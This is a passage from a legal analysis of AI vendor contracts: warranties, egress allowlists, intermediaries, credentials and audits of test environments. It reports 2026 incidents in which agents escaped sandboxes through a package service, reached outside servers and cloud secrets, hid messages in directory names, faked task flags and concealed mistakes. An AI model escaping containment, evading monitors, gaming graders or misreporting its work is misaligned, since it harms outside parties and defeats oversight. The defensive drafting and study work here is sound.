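Vendors have a better argument, which is that a single flaw in a shared runtime could affect every customer on the same night. If a vendor had 1,000 customers of Tarnfield's size and owed each a year's fees, the claims would total $1.2 billion. This is a serious reason to negotiate a cap, possibly including a limit on the vendor's total liability for one event. It is a weaker reason to replace the outcome warranty with a diligence warranty, which could leave a customer with nothing even when its own loss is small.

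The argument about allocating losses is also weaker for test environments, because an outcome warranty there would cover a loss that Tarnfield normally doesn't have. A controls warranty is more useful to Tarnfield because it identifies specific safeguards that an outsider can check. Tarnfield should probably ask for an outcome warranty on the agent runtime, a controls warranty on the test environment, and a separate controls warranty on the tools its agent uses. Vendors would also accept this more readily than an outcome warranty on everything.

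### Qualifiers

A vendor that agrees to a strict warranty will often try to soften it with qualifiers. The table shows how common qualifiers affect an outcome warranty. An outcome warranty gives the buyer nothing in the case of the permitted tool, so for that case the table shows how they affect a promise that the agent's tool can perform only the listed actions.

| Qualifier | Unknown flaw in a shared service | Environment wrongly left connected | Harm through a permitted tool |
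|---|---|---|---|
| "To Vendor's knowledge" | No breach until the vendor knows | No breach if nobody had noticed | No breach unless the vendor knew the tool could do more |
| "In any material respect" | Early contact may not count; a break-in should | Depends on whether harm to outsiders counts | Changed bank details count; a mislabeled invoice may not |
| "Except where caused by a vulnerability unknown to Vendor" | No breach | Still a breach | No breach if an unknown flaw widened the tool's powers; otherwise still a breach |

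The knowledge qualifier weakens the clause most. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, so the qualifier would have excused what was probably the most preventable kind of failure in 2026. It also benefits vendors that don't check for such connections.

If Tarnfield has to accept the knowledge qualifier, it should define whose knowledge counts. A definition limited to executives could have excused OpenAI for weeks after some of its staff had seen agents online in May. Tarnfield could propose: "Vendor's knowledge means what anyone working on the environment for Vendor knows, or would learn from a reasonable check of its connections." Because the definition includes what a reasonable check would reveal, Tarnfield could still bring a claim over an open connection that nobody had noticed.

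Some knowledge qualifiers are easy to miss. *Updating the Boilerplate* recommends a warranty that the AI tool "does not contain any known vulnerabilities" and that its use is secure. Although the article is written for customers, the word "known" limits the warranty against vulnerabilities. The warranty of secure use has no such limit, but "secure" is vague enough that the parties could dispute its meaning.

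A materiality qualifier is more reasonable, because an agent that loads one wrong web page technically breaches an outcome warranty. But it can be unclear to whom a failure must be material. The Hugging Face break-in was serious for Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customer data. A clause could settle this by treating a containment failure as material if an agent "uses credentials, runs code, or reads or changes non-public data on a system outside the Boundary, whoever owns that system".

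An exclusion for unknown vulnerabilities would have protected OpenAI on the main facts of July. It should not protect a vendor that left a connection open, because in those cases there was no flaw to exploit. The vendor might still argue that a bad setting is a vulnerability. *Updating the Boilerplate* gives "gaps in security measures" as an example of a vulnerability. That broad reading helps the customer when the vendor promises to have no vulnerabilities, but hurts the customer when the vendor excludes them. Tarnfield should limit the exclusion to defects in software code and state expressly that it does not cover configuration errors.

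The exclusion also needs a limit for repeated failures. OpenAI's agents got back online in July through a second flaw in the same package service. If each new flaw counts separately, the vendor could rely on the exclusion every time. The parties could add: "This exclusion does not apply to a service through which an agent or model has already crossed the Boundary."

These qualifiers also affect the other forms. A controls warranty given "to Vendor's knowledge" fails on the open connection just as an outcome warranty does. The unknown-vulnerability exclusion matters to a controls warranty mainly when the vendor has promised that a control will block traffic, since a vendor that promised only to install the control does not need the exclusion. A diligence warranty already excuses what a careful vendor could not have foreseen. Adding a knowledge qualifier would let a careless vendor defeat a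 claim that the buyer would otherwise probably win.

### Published controls as a benchmark

A buyer can take the controls in Annex C from SP 800-53, which covers boundary protection (SC-7, with many optional enhancements) and process isolation (SC-39). The vendor's security staff will probably know these controls already, and *Contract Architecture* recommends tying a vendor's commitments to specific standards wherever possible.

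The catalog contains blanks marked "organization-defined", which each organization fills in. If the contract cites a control by number without filling in its blanks, the vendor can argue that it may fill them in itself. The last column below shows how Tarnfield might fill in the blanks and adapt the controls to agents.

| Control | What it requires | Illustrative entry in Annex C |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(5) | Deny traffic by default and allow it by exception | "Applies to the agent runtime. The only exceptions are the Permitted Systems." |
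| SC-7(9) | Detect and deny outgoing traffic that threatens external systems | "Applies to the agent runtime and every test environment." |
| SC-7(18) | Stay secure when a boundary device fails | "If the egress filter fails, all agent sessions stop." |
| SC-7(28) | No direct connection to a public network | "Applies to the agent runtime and every test environment." |
| SC-39 | A separate execution domain for each process | "No other customer's agent uses the same sandbox." |
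| SC-4 | No unintended transfer of information through shared resources | "Includes package stores, caches and temporary files." |

SC-7(28) would have covered the open connections in Irregular's tests. It might not have covered OpenAI's failure, because NIST defines a direct connection as a dedicated link between systems, and OpenAI's sandboxes went through an intermediary. SC-7(5) has a similar gap if the contract lists the intermediary as an exception. SC-7(9) fits the events of 2026 best because it is meant to protect outsiders from traffic that starts inside. It is also the entry a vendor is most likely to resist, because "detect and deny" comes close to promising a result.

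SC-4 may not cover the agents' message board, because NIST's discussion excludes covert channels, in which someone manipulates a shared resource to get around limits on the flow of information. OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they encoded messages in directory names. Tarnfield would need to add its own sentence to override the exclusion, such as the earlier one on agents assigned to separate tasks.

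Compliance evidence can also address inbound traffic when the concern is outbound traffic. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, guidance from the US government's program for approving cloud services, describes one part of SC-7 as stopping unrestricted traffic from public-facing components into internal networks. A vendor could show excellent protection against intruders and still have weak controls on what its agents can reach outside. The annex should therefore specify outbound traffic wherever it matters.

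NIST is working on AI versions of the catalog, called overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. They may eventually save drafters much of this work. As of late October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still said the project "will develop" the series. The stated focus is protecting information and users, which may not cover a third party whose server an agent attacks. Until the overlays are final, a party that promises to comply with them would be agreeing to requirements it has not read.

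### When the standard changes

A contract can remain in force after the version of the standard it cites has been replaced. NIST changed the project's name from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems" on October 20, after an executive order directed federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". A contract that identified the overlays only by the old name would now need explanation.

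A clause that cites "SC-7(5)" without a revision number leaves room to argue about which systems the rule covers, because the text has changed. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces the older Revision 4, which applied the rule on denying traffic at "managed interfaces", meaning controlled connection points such as firewalls. Revision 5 lets an organization apply the rule at those interfaces, to systems it names, or both.

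The US Defense Department has had this problem in its own contracts. Its standard cybersecurity clause required contractors to follow whichever version of SP 800-171, a related NIST standard, was in effect when the department issued a solicitation. In 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3, which would have applied immediately to new solicitations (Morrison Foerster, *A Sigh of Relief*). On May 2 the department told its contracting officers to require Revision 2 instead (Wiley, *Not So Fast, NIST*, 2024). The fix was meant to give industry time for the transition. A July 2026 memo from the department, since renamed the Department of War, still set Revision 2 as the baseline.

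A reference to the standard "as amended" can therefore impose new duties on a vendor at short notice, or weaken a control that the buyer relied on. A fixed reference is predictable but can leave the buyer with an old standard for years. Tarnfield could fix the version and permit improvements: "References to SP 800-53 are to Release 5.2.0. Vendor may adopt a later release if doing so does not weaken any control in Annex C." A one-year contract needs little more, because the parties can update the annex at renewal. In a longer contract, they should set a date for reviewing the annex.

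*Contract Architecture* suggests looser wording for security, which lets the vendor replace the safeguards the customer approved before signing with "substantially similar" ones. Vendors need some freedom to replace their tools, but two filters can look similar and block different traffic, so Tarnfield should require any replacement to block at least as much as the original.

### When the model changes

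The model may change more often than the standard, and without announcement. *AI Procurement Clauses Lawyers Haven't Learned to Ask For* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes vendors replacing a model with a smaller one under the same product name, compressing it to save money, or adjusting its safety filter. It recommends "pinning", in which the contract names an exact model version, and the vendor keeps that version available for a set period and notifies the buyer before changing it.

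A more capable model is the bigger worry for containment. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, even if every control in Annex C is still in place. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. Tarnfield would bear much of the risk of an upgrade it didn't request under a controls warranty, while the vendor would bear it under an outcome warranty. A diligence warranty falls in between, because measures that are reasonable for a weak model may be inadequate for a strong one.

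The warranty should cover "any model that Vendor uses to provide the service". If it covered only the version named in the order form, the vendor could end the protection by installing a new version.

Pinning can also leave a buyer with a riskier model. Judging by Anthropic's simulation, a buyer that had insisted on keeping Mythos 5 would have had a more reckless model than the two newer ones. *Updating the Boilerplate* suggests a way to update the contract after major model changes, with a return to an earlier model as one possible remedy. Tarnfield probably needs a test before each change more than it needs a right to prevent changes: "Vendor will not use a new model for Buyer's work until it has tested the controls in Annex C with that model and given Buyer 14 days' notice."

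A vendor that adjusts its models every week will call this unworkable. The parties could limit the duty to changes in the model's weights or in the tools it can use, and let the vendor skip the notice period for urgent security fixes. The vendor should still have to run the test, since an update introduced the flaw that let Tarnfield's agent out in the eighth month.

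## Drafting the egress clause

The isolation clause limits an agent to an agreed list of systems. The egress clause sets out that list, how the vendor enforces it, and how it can change. Vendors and buyers often shorten this to "no internet access", which is rarely literally true of a working agent.

### Why agents need a network

Most agents need software packages, updates and outside tools. An agent that visits a website also has to look up the site's numeric address, usually by asking another computer. Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking* tells customers with private networks to keep these lookups inside the network. GitHub's preset allowlist for its Copilot coding agent includes certificate authorities so that the agent can check websites' security certificates.

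Even strict settings leave some access open. In "Sandbox" mode, the code interpreter that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells to agent developers can still reach Amazon's S3 storage service, according to AWS's *Resource management*. On Anthropic's hosted service, an agent with an empty allowlist can still use any files, memory and GitHub repositories that the customer has attached to the session.

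Some of an agent's traffic doesn't start in the sandbox. Anthropic runs its web search and page-fetching tools on its own servers, and if the customer hosts the sandbox, the environment's network settings don't limit those tools. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* makes a similar distinction between tool servers that the agent contacts from the customer's environment and those that OpenAI's service contacts. A vendor could therefore truthfully promise that "the sandbox has no internet access" while the agent searches the web. Tarnfield's order form avoids this problem by defining the agent runtime to include every service that the vendor uses to carry out the agent's actions.

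A few jobs need no egress, such as adding up a column in a file the customer supplied, but Tarnfield's invoice agent needs egress to three destinations.

### Default settings in the main products

Google sets opposite defaults for outbound network access in two similar products. Agents on its Gemini API start with unrestricted access, according to Google's *Environments in managed agents*. Agents on its cloud platform start with none, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. OpenAI's Agents API allows outbound access by default, while its hosted shell, a tool that lets a model run commands in a container, blocks it. Microsoft leaves outbound traffic open on its Foundry service unless the customer sets up network isolation.

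| Product | Documentation date (2026) | Default outbound access | What the buyer can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Managed Agents | November 24 | Unrestricted if created through the API; limited in Claude Studio | A list of hosts, plus switches for package sites and tool servers |
| OpenAI Agents API | October 26 | On | Off, or a list of up to 100 exact hosts |
| OpenAI hosted shell | November 22 | Off | A list for each request, within a list set by the buyer's administrator |
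| OpenAI Codex cloud | May 9 | Full during set-up, then off | A list of domains and permitted types of web request |
| Google Gemini API agents | October 30 | Unrestricted | Off, or a list of domains |
| Google Agent Platform agents | June 24 | Off | A list of domains |
| Amazon AgentCore code interpreter | May 27 | Most restrictive options on the ready-made version | On a custom version: Sandbox, public internet, or the buyer's private network |
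| Microsoft Foundry agents | May 31 | Open unless the buyer sets up isolation | All internet traffic, or approved destinations only |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | August 25 | Firewall on, with a preset allowlist | Custom entries, or no firewall |

A promise to apply "Vendor's default network restrictions" could therefore mean very different things at different vendors. The settings' names aren't reliable either. Setting the network to "disabled" blocks all outbound traffic at OpenAI and Google, but at Microsoft "disabled" means that managed network isolation is off. AWS's automatic compliance check for private networking, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails a code interpreter in Sandbox mode as well as in public mode.

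The term "agent runtime" can also mislead. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* uses it for the trusted environment that runs an agent's core logic, and describes the sandbox as a separate place for risky tasks. If a contract with Google left the term undefined, a warranty about the agent runtime might not cover the sandbox.

The clause should therefore describe what happens to the traffic: "Throughout the Term, the Agent Runtime will block all outbound traffic except to the Permitted Systems, whatever name Vendor gives the setting." Anthropic still labels its cloud sandboxes beta, so their buyers should also state that the clause applies to beta features.

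### What the clause must settle

Lee and Ramsden (2026), in *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment*, advise businesses to limit outbound access by default and to allow only narrow, monitored and time-limited exceptions. This is a good principle, but a contract needs more detail. It should settle:

- what happens to traffic that nobody has listed;
- which destinations the agent may reach, and for what purpose;
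- what an intermediary service may contact on the agent's behalf;
- which credentials the agent may use;
- how long an exception lasts;
- who may change the allowlist;
- which traffic the vendor logs.

### Tarnfield's three destinations

Tarnfield's agent originally downloaded its PDF program from a public site. Suppose the vendor now wants to supply it through its own package service, which stores copies of approved software and fetches new ones from the internet. The list still has three entries, and Annex B might read as follows:

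| Permitted System | Permitted use | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's accounting system | Read invoices and purchase orders; write the list of mismatches | A login limited to those actions |
| The central bank's exchange-rate site | Read the euro rate | None |
| Vendor's package service | Download the approved version of the PDF program | None |

The annex should give the exact host name for each entry, because products match names differently. At Anthropic, an entry for "example.com" doesn't cover "www.example.com". At GitHub, an entry for a domain covers all its subdomains, but the customer can limit an entry to one section of a site. OpenAI's Agents API requires a separate entry for any address a site redirects the agent to. If the central bank moved its exchange rates to a new address, Tarnfield's agent might stop working that night even though the old address was still on the list.

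An allowlist can also permit everything. Google lets customers add an asterisk as a catch-all entry, and several of its sample configurations include one so that the agent can reach other sites without the credentials meant for a particular one. A vendor that promised only to "use an allowlist" could therefore comply with a list that blocked nothing. Tarnfield's clause should add, "No entry may use a wildcard or catch-all unless Buyer has approved it in writing."

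### The package service

Suppose the first draft of the clause reads, "The Agent Runtime will make no direct connection to any system except the Permitted Systems." The package service is a Permitted System, but the draft doesn't limit what the service can reach over its own internet connection, so the clause could fail to cover an escape like the one at OpenAI.

The isolation clause deals with this by covering contact "through any other system that Vendor controls". That wording covers an agent that reaches a stranger's server through the package service, but it may also cover the ordinary download of the PDF program from the public site that publishes it. The parties could avoid that by adding the public site to Annex B, but the clause would then allow the agent to bypass the package service and contact the site directly.

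It is better to give the package service its own, shorter list. An illustrative redraft has four parts:

1. "The Agent Runtime will block all outbound traffic except to the Permitted Systems."
2. "A Permitted System is an Intermediary if Vendor, or anyone acting for Vendor, operates it and it can contact other systems."
3. "An Intermediary will contact only the sources that Annex B lists for it, and only to obtain the items listed there. Such contact is not a Containment Failure."
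4. "No agent will contact those sources directly."

Annex B would then name the public site as the package service's only source, and the PDF program as the only item.

| Event | Direct connections only | Direct or through the vendor's systems | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package service fetches the PDF program from the public site for the agent | No breach | Arguably a breach | No breach |
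| The agent reaches a stranger's server through the package service | Arguably no breach | Breach | Breach |
| The agent contacts the public site directly | Breach | Breach, unless the parties have listed the site | Breach |
| The central bank's server contacts another company | No breach | No breach | No breach |

A vendor that runs one package service for all its customers will object that it can't keep a separate list of sources for each of them. It could instead attach a single list for everyone and give notice before adding to it. Tarnfield would have less control, but it would at least know where the service could connect.

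A stricter version would require the vendor's staff to load approved packages themselves and keep the service disconnected from the internet while agents can use it. New versions, including security fixes, would then have to wait for someone to load them. That delay is a minor inconvenience for one PDF program but could be a serious one for a coding agent that uses hundreds of packages.

The vendor can't promise what intermediaries run by outside companies will contact. OpenAI advises caution with services that pass requests on to others, and recommends listing only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. Listing sites that let the public upload files is hard to reconcile with that advice. Yet the package switch on Anthropic's service allows access to GitHub and two other code-hosting sites along with the registries. Tarnfield's best protection is to leave such sites off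 the list.

### Credentials

Credentials largely determine what an agent can do at the destinations on its list. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* warns that an agent may use any credential it can reach to complete its task, and advises customers to supply only credentials whose full permissions they are willing to give the agent. Tarnfield should therefore create a new login for the agent, even if reusing an employee's would be quicker.

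The vendor can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. Google and OpenAI both offer a proxy that adds credentials to requests for approved destinations after the requests leave the sandbox. In the version that OpenAI's *Shell* describes, the model receives only a placeholder name. This makes the credentials harder to steal but doesn't limit what the agent does with them. If the credentials allow payment approvals, the agent can still approve payments through the proxy.

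A promise that the agent will hold "no credentials" may be too broad. When a customer hosts the sandbox for an OpenAI agent, the agent's code can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI, although that key can't authorize anything else. More accurate wording would be, "The agent will have access to no credentials except those in Annex B. Vendor will keep the accounting login outside the sandbox and add it only to requests to the accounting system."

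### Exceptions and changes

Suppose the PDF program fails one evening and the agent needs a replacement from a site that isn't on the list. If the clause has no procedure for exceptions, someone may open the whole network and forget to close it. The clause could read: "An exception must name one destination, a reason and an end time no more than 24 hours away. While it is open, the session that uses it will have no access to Buyer's accounting system." This prevents an agent with unusual network access from also reading Tarnfield's invoices from the system.

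Some products make temporary exceptions easy. OpenAI's hosted shell accepts a list of allowed destinations with each request, so an exception can end with the job that needs it, although the destination must already be on the administrator's wider list. On Anthropic's service, the vendor could create a separate environment for the exception and archive it afterward so that new sessions can't use it.

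Permanent changes need an owner on each side. On GitHub, repository administrators can add entries to the allowlist by default, though the organization's owners can stop them. A company that hasn't changed this setting may have dozens of people who can allow new destinations. Microsoft's managed network is stricter. A customer that has chosen to allow only approved destinations can approve more of them later, but can't switch the same resource to open internet access.

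The vendor can widen the boundary too. OpenAI's preset list for Codex has about 70 domains, including google.com and microsoft.com, and OpenAI updates it as developers' tools change. If Tarnfield's contract referred to a preset list like this one, or the one behind Anthropic's package switch, the vendor could add destinations without asking.

The clause could read: "Only Buyer's named approver may add a Permitted System, and only in writing. A change to a preset list that Vendor maintains does not change Annex B. Vendor may remove a destination immediately for security reasons and will tell Buyer the same day." Removal doesn't need approval because a delay could leave the agent connected to a compromised site. The parties should agree separately on who pays if an addition Tarnfield approved leads to a loss.

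They also need a record of each change, because the parties might otherwise disagree after a loss about which destinations were on the list that night. Anthropic doesn't keep versions of an environment's configuration and advises customers who change it often to keep their own record. The vendor should keep a dated copy of every version and send Tarnfield each new one.

### Which traffic to log

OpenAI recommends that customers of its hosted shell record both the hosts an agent requests and the actual outbound destinations. The difference matters most when requests pass through an intermediary. A log of Tarnfield's sandbox would show only that the agent had contacted the package service. The parties would need the service's own log to see where the request went next.

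Tarnfield should check that the product can produce such a log before it asks for one. As of May 31, Microsoft's managed network for Foundry didn't yet support logging outbound traffic, and customers had no control over its firewall apart from choosing the pricing tier. A customer that supplies its own network has much more control but more to set up. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes exportable records of an agent's runs and its calls to connected apps. These records would help Tarnfield see what the agent did in the accounting system, but they might not list every network destination.

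The log should also include blocked traffic, even though a blocked attempt isn't a containment failure. GitHub reports a blocked request to the user, along with the address and the command that made it. Several blocked attempts in one night might mean that a supplier has changed its website, or that an invoice contains hidden instructions. Suitable wording is: "Vendor will log the time, destination and result of every outbound connection, allowed or blocked, that the Agent Runtime or an Intermediary attempts."

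### What tight egress costs

Tight limits on outbound access make an agent less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outbound requests to make data theft harder, also disables or limits live web browsing and other features. OpenAI says the mode "is not intended for everyone", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. Some tool servers that OpenAI hosts for its Agents API currently work only with outbound access fully on, so a buyer that needs one of them can't use an allowlist for that environment.

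A tight allowlist would probably cost Tarnfield little. Suppose it stops the agent from finishing on five nights a year, and having staff match invoices by hand costs $400 each time, or $2,000 a year. In the earlier example, the agent canceled forty of a supplier's orders, which cost $450,000 before any recovery from the vendor. The allowlist would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a loss that size by about half a percentage point.

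A fixed list of permitted sites won't work for an agent that searches the web for new suppliers, because nobody can list those sites in advance. Anthropic recommends unrestricted networking only for this kind of work, and advises customers to keep secrets and sensitive files out of the sandbox. Tarnfield could run a separate search agent with open web access but no connection to the accounting system, and keep the invoice agent limited to its three destinations. The search agent could still cause trouble on other companies' sites, but it couldn't leak Tarnfield's invoices.

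The two agents need different warranties. An outcome warranty against contact with unlisted systems makes no sense for the search agent, which may visit any site. For that agent, Tarnfield could accept a controls warranty in which the vendor promises separate credentials, a log of destinations and human approval before the agent submits a form. If the vendor wants a higher fee for the outcome warranty on the invoice agent, Tarnfield can compare the extra fee with the loss it expects to avoid.

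Charging for every new destination would give Tarnfield a reason to ask for one broad entry instead of several narrow ones, which would weaken the list of approved destinations. The vendor would do better to include a reasonable number of changes in the annual fee and charge only for urgent reviews. The contract should also allocate infrastructure costs. Microsoft doesn't charge for its managed network, for example, but a customer that restricts traffic by domain name pays for the firewall that enforces the rules.

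Introducing the agent in stages can reduce the burden further. OpenAI admits that finding the right domains for Codex "might take some trial and error". Tarnfield could start with an empty allowlist and run the agent on copies of old invoices for two weeks. When Anthropic's sandbox refuses an ordinary web request, the error message includes the blocked host, so the trial would show which destinations the agent tries to use. Tarnfield would approve the destinations it recognizes and connect the live accounting system only after the list is settled.

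The trial might also show that some destinations are unnecessary. Anthropic's sandboxes come with several PDF tools, which may be enough for Tarnfield's invoices. If so, Tarnfield could remove the package service from Annex B and would no longer need the clause about intermediaries for this agent. It could also enter the euro rate itself, leaving the accounting system as the only destination, but someone would have to remember to do it every evening.

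## Warranties about audited test environments

Tarnfield's isolation and egress clauses mostly protect it in the agent runtime, where its own agent works. The warranty Kohel proposed also covers the environments in which vendors evaluate their models, and requires them to be "audited". These environments normally hold none of Tarnfield's data, so the vendor will probably reply that Tarnfield has no legitimate interest in them.

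### Why a buyer might care

Tarnfield could become a victim of a test that goes wrong. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 did not single out the vendor's customers, and an evaluator could one day invent a target called Tarnfield Supply. But the risk to any one company is tiny. If models under test broke into 30 of the roughly six million US businesses with employees in a bad year, and each break-in cost the victim $1 million, Tarnfield's expected loss for that year would be $5.

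The vendor will object, mostly correctly, that its customers face the same risk as everyone else and have no special claim to protection. A contract would still spare Tarnfield from proving negligence, and the vendor could offer that cheaply because few customers would ever use it. But Tarnfield shouldn't give up much to get it.

Shared infrastructure is a better reason to care about the test environment. If it uses the same package service, login system or cloud account as the agent runtime, a model that escapes a test might reach Tarnfield's invoices. OpenAI says its agents reached cloud secrets on July 19 through the research cluster they had taken over, but that it found no effect on customer data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment.

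Vendors will answer that research and products are separate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, stresses that research settings differ from customer settings, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Completed safety training is a reason to expect better behavior from the finished product, but it doesn't show whether the two environments share a server. If they share nothing, the vendor can safely promise: "No service, credential or network connection will give a model in a Test Environment access to the Agent Runtime or to Buyer's data."

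Such a promise could also miss a stage between testing and release, when OpenAI's employees use new models for real work. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk. Tarnfield's definition of a test environment covers places where the vendor "trains or evaluates" models, and everyday office work may be neither. The promise of separation should therefore also cover "any model that Vendor's staff use before its release".

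Tarnfield may rely on what the vendor learns from its tests. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. This finding may matter more to Tarnfield than the break-in at Hugging Face, because Tarnfield is paying for an agent that reports mismatches.

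A leaky test environment can also spoil the results. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI's agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks without completing it. A grader that checked only the flag would have counted this as success.

The vendor can fairly object that buyers don't choose an invoice agent because of a hacking test. A hospital that chose a model because of a published safety test would have a stronger case, and could list that test in an annex and ask for a narrow promise: "Vendor will tell Buyer if it withdraws or materially corrects a result listed in Annex D."

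### What "audited" can mean

Vendors could use "audited" for at least six kinds of evidence. The table describes their usual features, which a contract can change.

| Evidence | What someone examines | Period | Who may rely on it | Does it cover test environments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether a service provider's controls worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | The provider, its customers and other informed parties that the report identifies | Only if the provider's description of its system includes them |
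| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly checks | Anyone can read it, but outsiders normally have no claim against the certifier | Only if the stated scope includes them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI | Three years, with yearly checks | As for ISO/IEC 27001 | Possibly, if the scope includes model development |
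| Penetration test | Whether testers can get past the defenses | Days or weeks | The company that ordered it | Only if the company asked for that |
| Safety case | Whether evidence supports an argument that the risk is acceptable | Until the model or its safeguards change | Nobody outside the vendor, without a contract | Yes, if the vendor writes it for training or testing |
| Outside investigation | The questions that the vendor and investigator agree on | The dates they agree on | Usually nobody, although the public may read it | Yes, if the vendor gives access |

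An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report, but the provider's management writes the system description that determines what the firm examines. A buyer should read that description before the auditor's opinion. The report that OpenAI offers customers on its commercial services may well exclude the company's research clusters. A provider can also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the report, so an evaluation partner's controls could be missing even if the provider's own test environments are included.

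Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company's internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because they happened in a partner's environment. If so, a flawless SOC 2 report on Anthropic's own systems would have been accurate but would not have warned customers about the open connection.

The ISO certificates are less direct evidence of containment. A certifier checks that a company has a process for finding and treating its risks, and samples the results, but does not certify that a particular filter blocks traffic. Vendors may also mention a standard without claiming a certificate. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes its approach to safety risks as "informed" by standards including ISO 42001. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the security controls as aligned with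 ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. A buyer that wants certification rather than alignment should ask for the certificate and its scope statement.

In a containment test, testers have to start inside the sandbox and try to get out, whereas penetration testers usually start outside a company's systems. OpenAI ran a containment test after the Hugging Face incident, using its own strongest models. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. This is close to the test that Tarnfield needs, except that the vendor was testing its own systems.

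A passed audit can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox that failed in July. An auditor who visited in June would probably have approved the design. The auditor might have noticed the June 27 alert, but only if the review covered the environment's operation as well as its design.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those industries will be hard. A vendor that warranted a safety case for every test environment would therefore be promising something that OpenAI, at least, is still learning to produce. Tarnfield could instead ask for the safety documentation that the vendor already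 requires before a training run.

Cotra (2026), who took part in the investigation at OpenAI, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra argues that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to auditing a model's intentions, but a much weaker one to auditing network controls, since an engineer can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet. The warranty should use "audited" only for claims that can be checked in this way.

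### How outside reviews worked in 2026

METR did much of the outside review of AI developers in 2026. Its access and freedom to publish varied widely between reviews.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered only February 16 to March 16, after Anthropic's January incident and before the other test failures with known dates. In May, a participating vendor could truthfully have told customers that outsiders had assessed the risks from its agents, while other agents were already reaching the internet.

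For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. They answered seven agreed questions, mostly about how the agents behaved between July 7 and July 13. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims. Their work is valuable evidence about the agents, but it does not tell customers whether OpenAI repaired the boundary.

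OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators had agreed with OpenAI in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Such a statement is worth including in a contract because it lets readers distinguish a complete report from one with major omissions.

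OpenAI describes CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, as one of the external advisers that helped it validate its understanding of the incident. An adviser's involvement makes errors less likely, but the published conclusions are still OpenAI's. OpenAI did not specify in its August summary which conclusions CrowdStrike checked, so a buyer should not treat CrowdStrike's involvement as an audit of them.

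Anthropic's September agreement with METR gives investigators broader access. They can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with them. Both parties must agree to extend the eight-week term. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but a customer cannot enforce that intention.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to judge the risk low, mainly because its models' capabilities were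 limited. But examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a customer would conclude from the public report alone.

By November METR had better access but published less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it did so. A vendor would make a similar argument about its sandbox, that a detailed account of the defenses could help someone defeat them. Tarnfield can accept that argument and still insist on being told when the vendor has removed something important.

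| Review | What the reviewers saw | Vendor's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Over 1,000 transcripts, staff and requested data during six days on site | Could redact non-public information |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment report, October | The internal report only | Could redact or veto |
| METR on Anthropic's AI research, November | A private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

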